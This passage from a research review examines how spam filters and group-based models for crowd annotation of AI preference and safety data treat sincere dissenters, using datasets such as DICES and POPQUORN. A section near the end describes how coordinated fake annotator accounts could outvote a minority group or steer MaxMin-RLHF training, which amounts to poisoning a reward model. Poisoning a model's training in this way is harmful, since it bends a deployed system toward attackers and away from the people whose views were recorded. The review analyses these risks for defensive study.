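The sincere dissenter scores lowest on both kappa and CrowdTruth, well below two annotators who labeled without reading, because she disagrees with the majority every time and they disagree only half the time. Her CrowdTruth score falls further in the second round, to about 0.004, because the annotators who agree with her then have less weight.

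If everyone agrees on half of the pairs, her kappa rises to 0.2 and her CrowdTruth score to about 0.47, both above the spammers' scores (0 and 0.27). MACE still gives her a competence of zero. She matches its inferred truth on exactly half of the pairs, the rate expected from random guessing, and the model cannot represent a person who is reliable on one kind of question and holds a different view on another.

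### What the filters did to two real crowds

One of the two datasets is DICES-350, from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). For it, 123 people in the US judged the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters gave each conversation an overall rating of safe, unsafe or unsure. The researchers marked 19 raters (15%) as low-quality, partly because some had worked suspiciously fast and some had given every conversation the same rating.

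The other dataset is a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdsourcing site. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) asked 207 workers about pay, privacy and rejected work, and found spam by reading their written answers. The filtering study uses 16 of the questions, each with a seven-point scale, and counts 40 respondents (19%) as spammers.

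Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by each score, removed more and more of them from the bottom, and measured accuracy, the share of all annotators correctly classified as spammers or genuine. A filter that removes nobody correctly classifies 104 of the 123 DICES raters (85%) and 167 of the 207 survey respondents (81%). Accuracy rises above that only when more than half of the people removed are spammers. If a filter removed nine spammers and ten genuine raters from DICES, accuracy would be (94 + 9)/123 = 84%, slightly worse than removing nobody. Removing 19 DICES raters at random would give about 74%.

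On DICES, kappa and MACE beat this baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They did best at 2% to 4%, or two to five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remained in the data. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline. On the MTurk survey, no filter beat the baseline at any setting.

An earlier CrowdTruth study, cited by Fleisig and colleagues, reports 88% accuracy at removing spammers. In a crowd with the same share of spammers as DICES, that would be only three percentage points better than removing nobody.

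Accuracy also gives equal weight to keeping a spammer and removing a genuine annotator. For a developer who wants to keep minority views, removing a genuine annotator is often worse. A spammer who answers like everyone else barely changes the average, but removing a dissenter may remove one of the very few people who hold that view.

To see how filtering changed the opinions in the data, Fleisig and colleagues compared each item's average rating after filtering with the average among genuine annotators. All the methods eventually widened the gap between the two. On the survey, the gap changed little until the filters had removed about 5% of people, and then it grew. On DICES, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other filters.

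They also measured entropy, which is zero when everyone gives an item the same label and grows as labels spread out. For example, an 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, which falls to 0.50 if half the dissenters leave. Removing people at random did not generally lower the entropy, but all three filters did, and CrowdTruth lowered it most. Deleting people who click at random also lowers entropy, so a fall isn't necessarily harmful. But the filtered averages also drifted away from those of genuine annotators, and the two results together suggest that the filters were removing real disagreement.

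Some established rules remove far more than 2% to 4% of a crowd. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, mark a worker as a spammer when their agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task. They want to catch people in constant disagreement without penalizing those who differ from the majority, and they check a sample of the results by hand. But if a score follows a bell curve, about 16% of workers fall more than one standard deviation below the average, whether or not the crowd contains any spammers. (Requiring several low scores at once would flag fewer.)

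A developer can't use agreement to decide when to stop removing annotators. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the worst outlier always raises agreement among the rest, until only one annotator is left.

### Why the filters miss spammers

The scores of most known spammers, and the variety of their answers, fell within the range for genuine annotators. A small group stood out, mainly on DICES, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. MACE caught many of them, but CrowdTruth caught only some.

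To find out which behaviour each filter detects, Fleisig and colleagues also replaced the real spammers with simulated ones, who either answered at random or always gave the most common answer in the dataset.

| Spammers | Dataset | Kappa | CrowdTruth | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | DICES-350 | Beats removing nobody below 10% | Soon worse | Beats removing nobody below 10% |
| Real | MTurk survey | Never better | Never better | Never better |
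| Random answers | Both | Clearly better | Clearly better | Clearly better |
| Always the most common answer | DICES-350 | Never better | Never better | Perfect |
| Always the most common answer | MTurk survey | Never better | Never better | Never better |

All three filters work well on people who answer at random. Filters based on agreement have trouble detecting people who always give the most common answer, because that answer is often the majority's. Just over 60% of the DICES ratings are "safe", so a rater who marks everything safe agrees with about 60% of other people's ratings, compared with about 47% for someone who draws answers at random in the same proportions as the crowd. A genuine rater who finds more of the conversations unsafe than most people do can easily score below someone who marks them all safe without reading them.

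MACE caught these simulated spammers on DICES because its model allows for annotators who have zero competence and habitually answer "safe". It failed on the survey, where the same answer was the most common one for most questions. MACE treated that answer as correct, so a spammer who always gave it appeared to be always right, and genuine workers whose opinions differed appeared less competent.

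The reason for kappa's failure is less clear. Fleisig and colleagues attribute it to the high agreement that spammers get by repeating a common answer. But kappa subtracts chance agreement, so such a spammer should score exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary. For two spammers who repeat the same answer, the formula gives 0/0, so the failure may depend on how the software handled that case. Kappa did as well as MACE on the real DICES spammers.

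The paper concludes that spammers are often less random than genuine annotators. This finding rests mostly on DICES, where one criterion for marking a rater as a spammer was giving every conversation the same label, so some of the uniformity was built into the definition. The survey avoids this problem because Huang and colleagues looked at written answers instead of ratings, and the filters did worse on it.

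CrowdTruth performed better in an earlier study of 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated by ten workers on a five-point scale of toxicity. Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, manually judged the labels of 60 workers with very high or very low scores. When they reduced the scale to toxic and not toxic, CrowdTruth's scores were close to their own (a mean squared error of 0.01), and the lowest-scoring workers had labelled at random. When they counted neutral ratings as toxic, the error rose to 0.18, and on the full scale it was 0.31.

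This supports using the score to find extreme cases on simple questions, after someone has chosen the cutoff by inspecting the data. But Balayn and Bozzon sampled only from the two ends of the scale, which left out most of the workers a developer would be unsure about. They also report that CrowdTruth could not distinguish workers who made occasional mistakes from those whose valid judgements differed from the majority's. They put this uncertain group at 2.33% of workers, which they considered acceptably small. After they removed the spammers, only 10.5% of the remaining workers always agreed with the majority.

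### Political leanings of the people removed

A filter that removes few people can still remove them unevenly. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) applied CrowdTruth to two collections of online comments and removed every rater who scored below 0.1, a cutoff they chose from the distribution of scores. Raters judged the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in one collection, and the offensiveness of comments on the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox and MSNBC in the other.

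| Raters removed | Republican-leaning | Democrat-leaning | Independent-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings | 12 of 232 (5.2%) | 3 of 352 (0.9%) | 2 of 219 (0.9%) |
| YouTube comments | 9 of 262 (3.4%) | 8 of 247 (3.2%) | 8 of 217 (3.7%) |

In the toxicity data, the filter was about six times as likely to remove Republican-leaning raters as other raters. Of the 17 raters it removed, 12 leaned Republican. If removal were unrelated to politics, the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a thousand. The filter removed only 2% of all raters, which is within the range that worked best on DICES, so a low overall removal rate doesn't guarantee similar rates across groups.

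Filtering raised agreement among Republican-leaning raters from 0.185 to 0.307, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only from 0.283 to 0.293 among Democrat-leaning raters. Republican-leaning raters went from the lowest agreement of the three groups to the highest. A developer who saw only the remaining raters' data would underestimate how varied Republican-leaning raters' views had been.

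Neither collection identifies spammers, so the 12 may have been careless, sincere or a mixture of both. The design of the toxicity data may also have contributed. Each batch of 20 comments had at most five raters, and the typical comment had three, so a rater's score could depend on two other people. Because 29% of the pool leaned Republican, a Republican-leaning rater had about an even chance of being grouped with two people who did not. The YouTube comments typically had 19 raters each, so a score depended less on who else was in the group. This explanation fits the near-equal removals in the YouTube data, but Pandita and colleagues did not test it.

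### From ratings to pairs of answers

The two datasets in the spam-filtering study contain no preference labels. Fleisig and colleagues considered using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but neither identifies any spammers. In several other datasets, only one annotator had been removed or the spammers' answers had since been lost.

Showing answers in pairs makes it easier to catch a spammer who always picks the one on the left. If the interface randomizes which answer appears on each side, a genuine annotator picks the left one in roughly 40 to 60 of 100 pairs, so someone who picks it 100 times stands out. A spammer who always picks the longer answer is harder to detect, because many people like detail and will often make the same choice.

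Agreement scores are also less precise in most preference data. Everyone in DICES and the MTurk survey answered every item, so each score drew on more than 100 other people. In a typical preference dataset, two annotators may have rated only a few of the same pairs, or none. If two people agree 70% of the time in the long run, their agreement over ten shared pairs will typically fall between 55% and 85%. Which annotators score in the lowest 3% would therefore depend partly on chance, so the 2% to 4% range may not apply to these datasets.

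### Attention checks, timing and gold questions

Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence from outside the labels, such as how long annotators take and how they answer test questions. These checks don't measure agreement with the majority, but they can each exclude genuine annotators for different reasons.

An attention check is an item with an obvious instruction, such as "choose the left answer here". Genuine annotators sometimes fail one for innocent reasons. Suppose 150 of 1,000 annotators are spammers, and a check catches 80% of them but also 5% of everyone else. Removing everyone who fails it would exclude 120 spammers and about 43 genuine annotators, who make up about a quarter of those removed. Removing only people who fail two checks would exclude 96 spammers and about two genuine annotators, if failures are independent. They may not be, because someone who fails one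 check because they struggle with the language of the instructions will probably fail the second for the same reason.

Response times are easy to record. The DICES team calculated a median of 120 seconds and looked at how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of that. A fast rater may be a spammer, but may also read fluently or have a firm opinion. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses a model in which strong preferences produce quick choices, so a strict minimum time could disproportionately exclude people with the clearest views. Minimum times are also easy to evade. MTurk workers told Huang and colleagues that they often do something else until the time has passed. One worker also said that very high pay makes people rush, because others will soon take the remaining tasks.

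According to the published figures for DICES, the team removed 14 of the 61 men after these quality checks, but only five of the 62 women and none of the 22 Latine raters. Only 19 people were removed, so chance could explain much of the difference, and the men may have been less careful. But one of the criteria, giving every conversation the same rating, could also exclude a sincere rater, such as someone who reads all 350 conversations and marks each one as safe because they believe that words alone do no harm.

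The DICES data show how unreliable gold questions, the trusted test items described earlier, can be on matters of judgement. In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these cases the experts called the conversation unsafe while the majority called it safe. If a developer picked ten conversations at random from the dataset as gold questions, used the experts' answers and required at least seven correct, a rater who always sided with the majority would fail almost half of the time. The workers who rated the Wikipedia comments for toxicity had also passed a test with ten gold questions, and Balayn and Bozzon's account doesn't show whose views that test had already excluded.

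Dumitrache and colleagues used a different safeguard against laziness, requiring workers to give a written explanation whenever they chose the quickest option, that no annotation applied. This makes spamming slower without requiring any particular answer, though it may deter people who find writing hard.

Many projects also admit only workers with a good record on the platform. When Huang and colleagues ran their survey, MTurk no longer offered its "Masters" qualification, so requiring it excluded everyone who had joined after 2019. Requesters often also require a very high approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that other requesters accepted. If those requesters rejected answers for differing from the majority's, a dissenter would lose access to later projects too. Huang and colleagues required an approval rate of only 97%, lower than usual, to hear from people whom such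 filters exclude. They then dropped 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

To find out whom any of these checks excludes, researchers need to know the annotators' backgrounds, which workers don't always report truthfully. In the same survey, 52% said that questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully, 42% said so of gender and 32% of education. Many do so to protect their privacy. If a check removed more older workers than younger ones, these answers might not reveal it. Methods that group annotators by their stated background, such as NUTMEG, would face the same problem.

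## Simulated crowds: grouping annotators before judging their reliability

Kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE all compare an annotator with the whole crowd, so a devout annotator can score below people who never read the answers. It would be fairer to compare her with people who share her outlook. If she agrees with other devout annotators nearly every time, she is probably reading carefully, and if she agrees with them only half the time, she may be guessing. To do this, a developer has to know which annotators belong together and have enough labels from each group, both of which are hard.

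### One true label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds the comparison into a statistical model. It describes each annotator as MACE does, by a competence θ and a personal spamming habit ξ. Unlike MACE, it gives each item one true label per group instead of one for everybody, so θ becomes the probability that an annotator copies their own group's true label. Its prior gives every possible label the same probability of being the true one. Ivey and colleagues follow the usual practice of calling any departure from the true label "spam", whatever its cause.

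The developer supplies the labels and each annotator's group, and the software estimates the rest by variational Bayes. This method is related to expectation-maximization, but it keeps a range of plausible values for each competence instead of a single best guess. The estimation starts from the assumption that most competences are near 0 or 1, as in the most accurate version of MACE.

Suppose four secular annotators prefer answer A and one devout annotator prefers answer B. Each has a competence of 0.8, meaning that they give the true label with probability 0.8 and otherwise pick at random, so they are right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If everyone shares one true label, each vote multiplies the odds for the chosen answer by nine. The odds in favour of A are then 9⁴/9 = 729 to 1, and the devout annotator appears to have made a mistake. NUTMEG calculates the odds separately for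 each group, which gives 6,561 to 1 that the secular group's label is A and 9 to 1 that the devout group's label is B.

The dissenter's view is kept, but it rests on a single label that has a 10% chance of being wrong, with no other annotator from her group to correct it.

### Results on a simulated crowd

Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated annotators because they needed to know what annotators truly thought. They created 500 items with two possible labels and 150 annotators, split at random into an 80% majority and a 20% minority. They also chose what share of the items would be divisive, meaning that the two groups held opposite opinions on them. Each annotator had their own rate of answering at random instead of giving their group's opinion, and these rates averaged between 0 and 25% across the crowd. Each item kept five labels, an average of about 17 per annotator.

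NUTMEG recovered most of the true labels for both groups. Majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two other models were accurate for the majority, but became less accurate for the minority as the share of divisive items grew. This was almost unavoidable, because each gives only one answer per item. If 30% of items are divisive, a method that recovers the majority's opinion perfectly is wrong about the minority's opinion on 30% of items.

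NUTMEG's competence estimates also correlated more strongly with the annotators' true competence, averaging 0.81 against 0.58 for MACE. Each method's correlation was about the same for majority and minority annotators. MACE could still score minority annotators too low as a group, because subtracting the same amount from each of their scores would not change the correlation within the group.

As the average spam rate rose from 0 to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy on minority labels fell by only 4.22% on average. Spam also made NUTMEG overestimate disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed and underestimate it when they nearly always did. With 25% spam, for example, an item's only minority label is wrong 12.5% of the time, which may lead the model to find a disagreement that doesn't exist.

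The simulation was close to a best case. Everyone in a group held the same opinion, the model knew each person's group, and there were no attackers. The spammers answered at random, a behaviour that every filter in the previous tests caught easily. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real crowds meet them.

### Too few labels from small groups

A model can't recover an opinion that nobody recorded. If 20% of annotators belong to a minority and five randomly chosen annotators label each item, the chance that an item gets no label from the minority is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The table gives this probability for other group sizes.

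| Minority's share of annotators | Items with no minority label | Items with exactly one | Labels per item needed for 95% of items to have at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 36% | 9 |
| 20% | 33% | 41% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 33% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 20% | 59 |
| 2% | 90% | 9% | 149 |

When a minority makes up 20% of annotators, only about a quarter of items have labels from at least two of its members, the minimum needed to check one member against another.

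NUTMEG can fill in a group's missing labels using its labels on other items. If the majority called an item safe and no minority member labelled it, the model averages the minority's labels on the other items that the majority called safe. If the minority agreed on 80% of those, the missing label gets an 80% probability of "safe", so the best guess is that the minority agrees. This guess is wrong for the items on which the two groups disagree.

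In a second simulation, Ivey and colleagues varied the size of the minority and the number of labels per item, with 10% spam and 20% of items divisive. NUTMEG needed five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy on the opinions of a 30% minority, and would have needed more than 15 for a 10% minority. Copying the majority's opinion would already be right on 80% of the items, so 92% accuracy means that NUTMEG cut the error rate from 20% to 8%.

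They recommend having each group label enough items instead of simply buying more labels. For example, a developer could reserve two of the five places on every item for minority annotators. In the simulated crowd, this would take 1,000 labels from 30 people, or about 33 each, while the other 120 people would supply 12 or 13 each. The minority would then provide 40% of the labels, so the developer would have to reduce the weight of those labels again before training a single reward model. Each minority annotator, including any who were careless or hostile, would also have more influence over the group's recorded opinion.

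The problem is far worse in preference datasets with one label per pair. With a 20% minority, 80% of the pairs have no minority label, and no pair has more than one.

### A test on politeness and offensiveness

Ivey and colleagues also tried NUTMEG on POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known age, race, gender and education rated how polite or offensive texts were. They reduced the five-point ratings to two categories, ran NUTMEG once for each of these traits, and trained a small language model to predict each group's labels. They then compared the predictions with ratings from separate annotators.

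On politeness, the model trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to the groups' actual ratings than models trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every individual label. On offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The researchers read the offensiveness data and found most texts open to personal interpretation. For instance, some people minded an encouraging remark that contained a swear word, and others excused an unkind one that might have been sarcastic. Grouping people by age or race can't explain such reactions if they don't vary with either.

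This is useful evidence that grouping can help on real ratings and need not do harm when it doesn't help. It is less informative about the smallest minorities, because the researchers excluded any group that supplied 5% of the labels or less. POPQUORN also doesn't identify spammers, so the test can't show whether the labels that NUTMEG overruled were careless.

### Finding groups from the answers alone

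Most preference datasets don't record annotators' backgrounds, so a developer can group people who answer alike. Ivey and colleagues suggest feeding such groups into NUTMEG, but they didn't test this.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for grouping annotators by their preference labels. The developer chooses the number of groups, and each group gets its own reward model. For each annotator and each reward model, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's choices. It assigns the annotator to the group whose model gives the largest product. It then retrains each reward model on its group's labels, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximization that keeps all of an annotator's labels in one group.

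Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, each assigned one of two sets of preferences. After four rounds, it had sorted them all correctly. The two groups were the same size, though, and unequal sizes can matter. In the same paper, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal, but with only 42% accuracy, worse than chance, when the first group was ten times as large.

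Sorting real people is harder, because only the pairs on which the groups differ help show which group an annotator belongs to. Suppose the two groups prefer opposite answers on 20% of pairs, and annotators mislabel a fifth of those by mistake. An annotator with 17 labels has judged three or four such pairs. With three, she has about a 10% chance of mislabeling most of them, in which case the algorithm will probably put her in the wrong group. With nine, that chance is about 2%.

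Small groups cause a second problem, since each reward model learns only from its own group's labels. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served two groups about equally only when the minority made up at least roughly 20%. Their alternative assumes that people in different groups care about the same features but weight them differently. It learns the features from everyone's labels and each group's weights from that group's labels. In theory, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the total number of labels instead of the number from the group. For a group with 100 of 10,000 labels, this is a tenfold difference.

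In practice, the advantage of sharing features depended on the task. On film reviews, a 1% minority's average score was 0.687 with shared features and 0.590 without, compared with 0.808 for a model given the true preferences. On mathematics problems, sharing helped minorities of up to 10% but was slightly worse at 15% and 20%. A group with enough labels may do worse when the majority's labels also shape the features. Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that they knew everyone's group, and suggest the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm for developers who don't.

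Other successors do not assign people to fixed groups. *MiCRo* (2025) also combines several reward models, but it assigns a hidden group to each preference pair instead of each annotator, and lets the prompt change how likely each group is. One person can then side with the majority about computer code and with a minority about grief. However, a person's consistency across pairs no longer helps identify the group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that choices between two answers may not be enough to separate hidden groups without additional structure or richer feedback. The theorem about anonymous labels described earlier leads to the same conclusion.

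*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) looks for shared directions of preference instead of groups. The method represents each option as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected option from the chosen one, and finds the directions in which these differences vary most. A new person then gets a weight for each direction, based on a few of their own choices. The method worked without annotators' identities, but it was more accurate with them in five of six simulated driving and robot tasks. In a kitchen task with two possible goals, accuracy was 100% with identities and 90.4% without, compared with 50% for a single reward model. The users were simulated and each wanted one clear goal, which is very different from people comparing two answers about grief.

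### Spammers, attackers and people who fit no group

None of these papers tested clustering on the annotators a cleaning method most needs to tell apart. The assignment rule in *MaxMin-RLHF* is simple enough that we can work out how it would group them.

A simulated crowd might have 100 annotators who each judge 20 pairs like the one about grief, with the sides in random order. Sixty always prefer the secular answer, 20 always prefer the religious one, and 20 are spammers who always click left. If the annotators are split into two groups, each with its own reward model, one model settles near the secular view and the other near the religious view. Each spammer has chosen about ten answers of each kind, so both models fit the spammers equally badly, and which group a spammer joins is arbitrary. If ten spammers land in each group, they do more damage to the smaller religious group, where they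 supply a third of the labels, than to the secular group, where they supply a seventh.

Adding a third group can solve this. A reward model that gives every choice a probability of 50% fits a spammer about 27,000 times better than a model that gives one side 90%. If the algorithm finds this solution, it puts the spammers in one group, and a developer who looks at which side they clicked will see what they are doing. Spammers who always choose the longer answer would still pass for people who enjoy detail, since the same reward model fits both.

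Grouping annotators by demographics spreads spammers across the groups rather than gathering them in one. In a small group, a few people with the same lazy habit can outnumber the attentive members on an item. NUTMEG may then treat their answer as the group's opinion, as MACE did with the whole crowd on the MTurk survey.

A coordinated attack works better against grouping than against most other filters. Attackers who copy the religious annotators join their group, agree with its members and receive high reliability scores. Attackers with a different aim form their own group and agree with each other perfectly. *MaxMin-RLHF* then trains the language model for whichever group is currently worst off, so a small group with demands that cannot be met could steer much of the training.

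Grouping annotators by stated background can also reduce the number of accounts an attack requires. Attackers would need more than 150 accounts to outvote all 150 annotators in the NUTMEG simulation on every item, but only 31 to outvote the 30 minority annotators within their group, provided each account claimed to belong to the minority. The real members would then contradict the label inferred for their group and look incompetent. Verifying identities would make this attack harder but reduce annotators' privacy.

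Grouping only partly protects an annotator who holds two minority preferences. Suppose she prefers religious answers and short answers, and 20% of annotators hold each preference, independently of the other. Twelve of her 20 pairs differ in religious content and eight differ in length. The assignment rule puts her in the group that prefers religious answers, but most of that group likes longer answers, so her eight choices of a short answer look like mistakes. She matches her group on 60% of pairs, and a model of attentiveness would estimate that she reads one pair in five and guesses the rest.

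Creating a separate group for every combination of preferences would fix this in principle, but only 4% of annotators share both of her preferences. That is six people in a crowd of 150. With five labels per item, 82% of items would have no label from any of them. Shared features or directions suit her better. She can have high weights for both faith and brevity, and everyone who holds either preference provides labels that help define the corresponding feature or direction.

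The hardest case is a person whose view nobody else shares. If there are only a few large groups, she looks unreliable in all of them. Giving her a group of her own doesn't help, because NUTMEG then has nothing to compare her with. If she gives her group's true label with probability θ and otherwise picks one of two labels at random, the chance of seeing each label is θ/2 + (1 − θ)/2, which is one half whatever θ is. Her labels contain no information about her competence, so the estimate depends entirely on the model's prior, though asking her the same questions more than once would help.

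### Objections to sorting people into groups

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that a group's average doesn't uniformly predict what its members think. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Annotators' backgrounds seem to matter most for socially charged judgements such as toxicity. For word similarity or sentiment, studies have not found that background consistently explains how people label, and adding it to a model may help little.

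In NUTMEG, this reduces accuracy and can also make honest annotators look like spammers. If 60% of devout annotators prefer the religious answer and 40% prefer the secular one, the model tends to infer "religious" as the group's true label and treats the 40% as spamming. Those annotators agree with the majority of the whole crowd, and lose credit only because they are compared with other devout annotators. A minority can therefore still be outvoted within its own group. Xu and Jurgens similarly note that methods that pull individuals towards their group can flatten the variety within it and, where there is little data, produce stereotypes.

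Grouping annotators by their answers avoids assuming that devout people think alike, but someone has to choose the number of groups. A common approach is to add groups until another one no longer noticeably improves predictions of held-out choices. This favours large groups. Suppose a new group raises the predicted probability of its members' choices from 0.2 to 0.9. The average log-probability across all labels improves by 0.30 if the group makes up 20% of the crowd, but by only 0.03 if it makes up 2%. A developer could easily dismiss the second improvement as chance. Kalra and colleagues chose the number of directions by trial and error, and list the need to fix it in advance as a limitation. Using many groups may also be impractical, since *MPO* (2025) describes training several reward models as expensive and balancing their competing aims as unstable.

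Privacy is the other main objection. Ivey and colleagues concede that their method could lead developers to collect more personal data, but judge that better representation outweighs the risk. The people whose data is collected may disagree. Many MTurk workers have also admitted to giving false answers, which would weaken the method. If ten of the 30 minority annotators in the simulation hid their membership, the share of items with no label from an acknowledged minority annotator would rise from about 33% to 49%. Those ten would also be treated as majority annotators who are repeatedly wrong.

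Clustering doesn't require asking such questions, but it may reveal the same information. A group of annotators who reliably prefer religious answers is, in effect, a list of people who are probably religious. Developers would need to protect that list as they would questionnaire responses.

### Models of individual annotators

A developer can also model each annotator individually instead of grouping them. Some methods surveyed by Xu and Jurgens give each annotator a separate output on a shared network, while others represent each annotator as a list of numbers learned from their labels. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices, without retraining.

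Because most people supply few labels, the more successful methods use partial pooling, which combines each person's own labels with the population's pattern. For example, if the population chooses religious answers 20% of the time and this counts as much as ten labels, someone who has chosen the religious answer five times out of five gets an estimate of (2 + 5)/(10 + 5), or 47%. Someone who has chosen it 50 times out of 50 gets 87%. Pooling protects the model against a few careless clicks, but a dissenter has to supply many more labels than a typical annotator before the model's estimate for her is accurate.

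In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of ratings. They hid some of each dataset's labels and compared the algorithms' predictions with the hidden labels. The algorithms used people's past ratings and no demographic data.

The algorithms predicted dissenters less well. For each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others in the same dataset, the mean squared error rose by 0.025 of the scale's squared range (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), or 0.4 on a five-point scale. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. To their surprise, the number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference.

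The second result doesn't contradict the simulations, in which small groups needed more labels, because it concerns how many items each person had judged rather than how many members of a group had judged each item. It is also a correlation, since the researchers compared people who happened to give more or fewer ratings and didn't test what happens when the same dissenter gives more.

The first result also doesn't show how much of the gap affects sincere minorities. An annotator who chooses answers by tossing a coin often disagrees with others, and no model can predict her choices. One who always prefers the minority's answer disagrees even more often, but a model that had learned her view could predict her perfectly. Lowmanstone and colleagues assumed that the original datasets contained genuine judgements, so their measure of disagreement includes both kinds of annotator.

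## What real annotators' disagreements and repeated ratings show

Models that predict individual annotators' ratings do worst on people who often disagree with others, but the errors don't show whether those people were careless or sincere. Other researchers have examined disagreement more directly by reading the pairs of answers that annotators disagreed on, comparing annotators' backgrounds, or letting people accept several answers at once. One team checked whether people gave the same rating when asked twice.

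### What annotators disagree about

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues obtained every annotator's label for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 pairs that NVIDIA had dropped for high disagreement. They called a pair divergent if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

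To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers studied 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then independently categorized 50 more pairs from each dataset. The columns below add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
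| Task | Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
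| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server's qualities in the first person, and the other displays a command line and waits for input. Both answers rest on reasonable readings of the request, so a vote between them is weak evidence of quality.

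Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in preference, not annotator error. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements.

The table doesn't show that annotators' errors are rare, though. Its last row counts mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. It has no row for misclicks, because nobody can detect one by reading the two answers. One answer is nearly always longer than the other, so a disagreement caused by a misclick could easily count as a dispute about length. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

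The amount of disagreement also isn't enough to tell whether annotators have different preferences or are making mistakes. If four annotators all preferred the same answer but each misclicked 10% of the time, 34% of pairs would still have a split vote (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴).

The categories make it plausible that a careful person could have chosen either answer in most divergent pairs, so a developer has no good reason to assume that the dissenting label is a mistake. Many of the labels that a filter against dissent would remove reflect taste in length and layout, and losing them may matter little. But a rule that drops every divergent pair also drops the disputes about safety and refusals, which matter more.

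### How far background predicts ratings

If all disagreement came from random mistakes, groups of annotators would give the same average ratings unless one group made more of them. A gap between groups that rated the same items is therefore evidence of a real difference. The DICES data, on which Fleisig and colleagues tested spam filters, suit this comparison well.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 1,340 DICES conversations and 252 raters in the US and India. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, a panel of three Black raters would call the conversation unsafe by majority vote 78% of the time, and a panel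 of three White raters would do so 30% of the time. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their point. Because the groups are small, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points.

Across all the conversations, ethnicity and gender interacted strongly, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, so a developer who compared only men with women could miss the difference. Indigenous and South Asian raters responded especially strongly to how harmful a conversation was, but only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so findings about them are tentative.

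The way the team prepared the data affects these comparisons. They flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeated one answer or took an unusual amount of time, then inspected their answers by hand and removed 31 raters. If some of the 31 were sincere outliers, the remaining data understate how much people differ. The overall safety rating also magnifies mistakes, because it combines a rater's answers to many questions and a single "unsafe" answer makes the whole conversation unsafe. With 16 questions, a rater who wrongly ticks "unsafe" 1% of the time will mark 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe.

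Which group agrees most depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed with each other most on a standard reliability measure, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. A developer could therefore call the same group careless or cohesive, depending on which measure they used. Aroyo and colleagues write that separating sincere disagreement from noise in the DICES dataset needs more work.

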